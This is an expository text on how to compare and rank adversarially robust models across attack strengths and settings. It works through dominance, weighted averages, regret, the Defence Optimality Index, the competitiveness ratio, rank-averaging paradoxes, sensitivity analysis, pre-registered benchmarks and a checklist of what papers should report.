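Simulated attacks can differ from real ones in strength and kind, so a buyer often has to choose a system without knowing which attack settings are realistic. Comparing the systems over a range of settings helps, but every way of combining the results depends on some assumption about which settings matter.

Suppose a company wants to use one of the four robust networks that Risse and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. It doesn't know whether attackers will change colour values by up to 1/255, 4/255 or 8/255 of their range. Adversarial training (AT) had the lowest error at 1/255, while KW had the lowest at 4/255 and 8/255.

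### Full curves and dominance

Publishing every system's full robustness curve requires the fewest assumptions, because readers can look up the limit they care about. Risse and colleagues want this to become standard practice, though they admit it takes a lot of computation for large models. The curves still depend on the distance measure and the search effort, and if two curves cross, they don't establish which system is more robust overall.

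One system dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Dominance can therefore produce a winner without any weighting. At the three tested limits, KW and MMR + AT both dominate MMR-UNIV, so the company can drop MMR-UNIV. None of the remaining three dominates another. KW would dominate MMR + AT, but its error at 1/255 is one point higher (43% against 42%). Even a slightly higher error at one setting rules out dominance, however much lower the error is at the others.

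It also assumes that nothing unexpected happens between the tested settings. This can be partly checked for attack strength, because the error on a robustness curve never falls as the attack gets stronger. Between 4/255 and 8/255, KW's error is at most 73% and MMR-UNIV's is at least 74%, so KW has the lower error throughout. Between 1/255 and 4/255, KW's error could be as high as 57% and MMR-UNIV's as low as 54%, so their curves might cross there.

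### Averages, worst cases and regret

If no system dominates, the company can compute a weighted average of each system's errors, Σ w(s)Eᵢ(s), where Eᵢ(s) is the error of system i at setting s and the weights w(s) add up to 1. Ideally, the weight of a setting reflects how often it will occur and how much an error would cost there. AT beats KW by 5 points at 1/255 but loses by 11 points at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. If the smallest limit has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, AT has the lower average only when

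5w > (11 + 19)(1 − w)/2, which means w > 75%.

The company can therefore choose KW over AT without knowing the right weights, as long as it doubts that 1/255 should get three quarters of the total weight. Splitting the remaining weight unequally moves this threshold only to between 69% and 79%.

A system that is a good compromise may not come first under any weighted average. MMR + AT ranks second at all three limits, but no choice of weights makes it the best. It beats KW only if the smallest limit has more than six times the combined weight of the other two, and it beats AT only if that limit has less than twice their combined weight.

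The area under the error curve, ∫ Eᵢ(ε) dε, weights every attack strength in the range equally, but the ranking it produces depends on where the range ends. If errors rise linearly between the tested limits, AT has the smaller area when the range starts at 1/255 and ends below about 2.9/255, and KW has the smaller area when the range extends further.

A cautious buyer might instead compare each system's worst case, max Eᵢ(s). But in a sweep over ε, the worst case is the result at the largest ε, so the tests at smaller values don't affect the comparison. If the sweep continues until every system fails, all the systems tie.

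Regret avoids that tie by measuring how much the buyer loses by not having picked the best system for each setting. The largest regret of system i is

max over s of [Eᵢ(s) − minⱼ Eⱼ(s)].

These are the results for the four networks, where lower is better:

| Training method | Equally weighted average error | Average error by area, 1/255 to 8/255 | Worst error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
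| AT | 66% | 68% | 92% | 19 points |
| KW | **58%** | **59%** | **73%** | **5 points** |
| MMR + AT | 63% | 65% | 84% | 11 points |
| MMR-UNIV | 73% | 75% | 91% | 18 points |

KW ranks first on every measure, which is a much better reason to choose it than ranking first on only one. Third and last place are less certain, because AT beats MMR-UNIV on both averages but loses to it by a point on worst error and largest regret.

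Regret gives a point of error the same weight at every setting, and it depends on which systems are compared. Without KW, the lowest error at 8/255 would be MMR + AT's 84% instead of 73%. AT's largest regret would then fall from 19 points to 8, and MMR-UNIV's from 18 to 16, so removing KW would reverse the order of these two networks.

### The Defence Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defence Optimality Index (DOI) as a way to rank defences without choosing an ε. For each test image, they find the smallest change that fools each defence, then keep the largest of these. The results describe an imaginary defence that does as well on every image as the best real one. The index compares areas under the curves of robust accuracy, ρ:

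DOI(f) = ∫ ρ(ε; f) dε ÷ ∫ ρ(ε; imaginary defence) dε.

Both integrals run from zero to the limit at which the imaginary defence fails on every image. No real defence withstands changes larger than that, so the upper integral equals the average size of the smallest successful change, counting images that the model already gets wrong as zero. The DOI therefore ranks defences by a mean, which a few very robust images can raise considerably.

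For example, suppose an attacker needs 4 colour steps to fool defence X on any image, while defence Y fails at 1 step on half of the images and at 9 on the rest. The averages are 4 for X, 5 for Y and 6.5 for the imaginary defence, so the DOI is 62% for X and 77% for Y. But under an attack of 3 steps, X gets every image right and Y gets only half right. If the integrals stopped at 6 steps, the areas would be 4 and 3.5, and X would come first. The DOI avoids the need to choose one ε by counting every strength equally until the last image fails, including strengths that attackers may never use.

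The choice of range can matter for real models. The CIFAR-10 defence with the highest DOI under ℓ∞ (87.7%) was about one percentage point less accurate at the usual limit of 8/255 than two defences with DOIs of about 84%. It ranks between 13th and 16th of 20 under the other three distance measures.

A defence's DOI also depends on its rivals, but less than its regret does. If a new defence survived 13 steps on every image, the scores of X and Y would halve, but their order would stay the same because every score has the same denominator. A new defence can change the order if the DOI is averaged over several distance measures. The best defence under ℓ1 scores 81.9% for ℓ1 and 43.3% for ℓ∞, an average of 62.6%. The best defence under ℓ∞ scores 25.5% and 87.7% respectively, an average of 56.6%. If a new defence increased the imaginary defence's area for ℓ1 by 40%, the averages would become 50.9%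 and 53.0%, and the order would reverse.

Scionis and colleagues give a separate ranking for each distance measure and have released a fixed set of defences for others to use as a reference. They warn that all their attacks follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could score too high.

### The competitiveness ratio

A buyer who expects several kinds of attack needs a way to combine them. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, including colour shifts and small distortions of shape, at 20 strengths each. Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so a low accuracy may reflect the attack more than the defence. The competitiveness ratio (CR) corrects for this by dividing a model's accuracy under each attack by a reference accuracy:

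CR = 100 × average over attacks of (model's accuracy ÷ reference accuracy).

The reference is a small network, ResNet-18, trained specifically against the attack being tested, with results averaged over three training runs. Because this reference is fixed, new leaderboard entries don't change the scores of old ones. A different reference network could change the ranking, though, because it would alter some denominators more than others.

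Dividing by the reference also gives difficult attacks more weight. Suppose the reference accuracy is 80% under an easy attack and 10% under a hard one. Model A scores 60% and 2%, and model B scores 40% and 6%. A has the higher average accuracy, at 31% against 23%, but its CR is 47.5 and B's is 55. B's lead of 4 points under the hard attack outweighs A's lead of 20 points under the easy one. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to measure progress on difficult research problems. A company that wants to minimise errors should prefer A if the two attacks are equally common and damaging.

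The benchmark's ℓ∞ limits rise in 20 equal steps to 0.1 (about 25/255), and 14 of them are above the usual limit of 8/255. With this range, weighting every limit equally makes most of the ℓ∞ score depend on unusually strong attacks.

Dai and colleagues also rank the models by their lowest ratio under any attack. The best average was 67.76, but the top three worst-case scores were only 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, so those three models had all practically failed. None of them was in the top three by average, and their order reversed when the researchers instead divided each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy.

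### Rankings that depend on the other entries

Some leaderboards average a system's ranks instead of its scores. This avoids the problem of different scales, but adding one system can then reverse the order of two others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by accuracy, response time and length, and averaged the three ranks. On one set of history questions, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5. Then they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than every other model, but faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5. Llama 2 pushed Claude down one place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. They found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

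Counting the settings at which one system beats another avoids this problem, because the count doesn't change when other models join or leave the comparison (*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, 2026). But the results can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched over sets of three measures. The count also ignores the size of each win.

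Similar tests can distort any average by counting the same thing twice. Sha and Zhao (2026) report in *BenchScope* that the six scores on a popular leaderboard for language models contain only about two scores' worth of independent information. When they weighted the six scores at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. Researchers who run a sweep can likewise vary the weights and report how often the winner changes.

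### Varying strength, variance and share together

The curves above vary only the attack strength. Researchers who study several settings often start from a baseline and change one setting at a time. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) calls this the simplest and most common form of sensitivity analysis. Changing one setting at a time misses interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another.

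The contamination model for review scores contains a clear example. These are the mean squared errors of the mean and the median for batches of 100 scores, with the error of the mean first:

| Attacked share p | Strength δ | Spread τ = 1 | Spread τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | **0.010** / 0.016 | **0.010** / 0.016 |
| 1% | 3 | **0.012** / 0.016 | **0.012** / 0.016 |
| 5% | 1 | **0.013** / 0.018 | **0.014** / 0.017 |
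| 5% | 3 | 0.037 / **0.022** | 0.038 / **0.020** |

Suppose the baseline is a share of 1%, a strength of 1 and a spread of 1. Raising any one of these alone leaves the mean ahead of the median, so the ranking would look stable after four experiments. Raising the share and the strength together puts the median well ahead. Testing all eight combinations reveals this reversal but takes twice as many experiments.

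*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) explains the problem geometrically. If the ranges of three settings form a cube with the baseline at its centre, changing one setting at a time can reach the faces but not the corners. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits in the cube. With three settings, that sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills less than 0.25%.

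When an experiment changes several settings together without testing the combinations separately, readers can't tell which setting affected the result. In the earlier experiment on federated learning, the attack became weaker as the number of attackers grew, so it was unclear which change had helped Huber's rule. Testing each attack strength with each number of attackers would have separated the two effects.

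A full grid with five values for each of three settings needs 125 experiments per system, which is practical for a formula but often not for a large model. Researchers can instead draw, say, 200 combinations at random and test every system on the same ones. The way they draw them also determines how much weight each range of settings gets. If the attacked share ranges from 0.01% to 10%, drawing it evenly puts about 90% of the experiments above 1%, while drawing it evenly on a logarithmic scale puts only a third there.

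For this reason, reporting the settings at which each system leads is more useful than reporting how often it leads. In the review example with a spread of 1, a website that is sure the share is at most 5% and the strength at most 1.9 can choose the mean without knowing either number exactly. In a real experiment, the boundary between two systems' regions would be blurred, and researchers should mark a combination of settings as unresolved when the difference between the systems could easily be due to chance.

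### Fixing the settings in advance

Researchers can still report selectively when they map which system wins at which settings, because they can choose the range of settings after seeing the results. They can prevent this by publishing the ranges, the systems to be compared, the scores and the weights before they run the main experiment. They can't specify an adaptive attack in advance, because it depends on the defence, but they can commit to the attackers' budget and what the attackers will know.

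Fixing a range too early is risky because every system may fail within it, or none may. A pilot test on systems outside the main comparison would let researchers adjust the range without choosing one that favours the system they prefer.

A more thorough remedy is to have one group design the systems and another design the tests. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) proposes this for statistical methods. It quotes the statistician Bradley Efron's remark that "it is very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison", partly because people put less effort into tuning the old method than the new one. Researchers would first collect the simulations, methods and performance measures from earlier papers in a field. Anyone with a new method would then run it on the stored data and compare it with the stored results. Anyone with a new simulation would run the existing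 methods on it, and other researchers would review the simulation as a contribution in its own right.

Their prototype uses simulations from four earlier studies to compare methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mostly positive findings. A recent method called p-uniform* performed consistently well on two of these sets but erratically on the other two, where some of the simulated literatures contained few or no negative findings. Testing on only the first two sets would not have revealed this problem. The researchers disclose that one of the three had helped develop a competing method in the benchmark, but other people had designed all the simulations.

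Such a benchmark needs computing power and maintainers, who may have favourites. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that the maintainers rerun a random part of each submission, and that others can copy the benchmark and continue it if the maintainers stop. Overall scores can still be manipulated. If the leaderboard averages over all conditions, someone can shift the scores by adding a simulation with very many conditions. If it averages over sets of conditions, they can do so by adding near-identical sets.

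Missing results can also distort a comparison, because a method that crashes on difficult data will look better if researchers leave those cases out. Attack tests have the same problem when a model returns no answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in half of its runs on the GitHub attacks. Bartoš and colleagues recommend reporting how often each method fails and showing the results under several ways of handling the failures.

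Applying the idea to attacks would be harder. A statistical simulation doesn't change when someone invents a new method, but attackers study new defences, and developers can train their defences on a public set of attacks. Stored results would become too optimistic unless somebody kept designing new attacks against both old and new defences. A shared benchmark could still rule out clearly weak defences with little effort. Bartoš and colleagues consider ruling out weak methods more important than finding a single best one.

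### What a paper should report

A paper that ranks systems by simulated attacks should include:

- the threat model, with the evidence or reasoning behind the range of each setting
- the search effort against each system, and whether a longer search changes the result
- the result of every system at every tested combination of settings, including crashes and missing answers
- the regions in which each system leads and those in which the order is unresolved, with the number of test inputs and training runs
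- the formula, weights and reference systems behind any overall score, and how far the weights must move before the winner changes
- which choices the researchers made before seeing the results, and which of the systems they developed themselves
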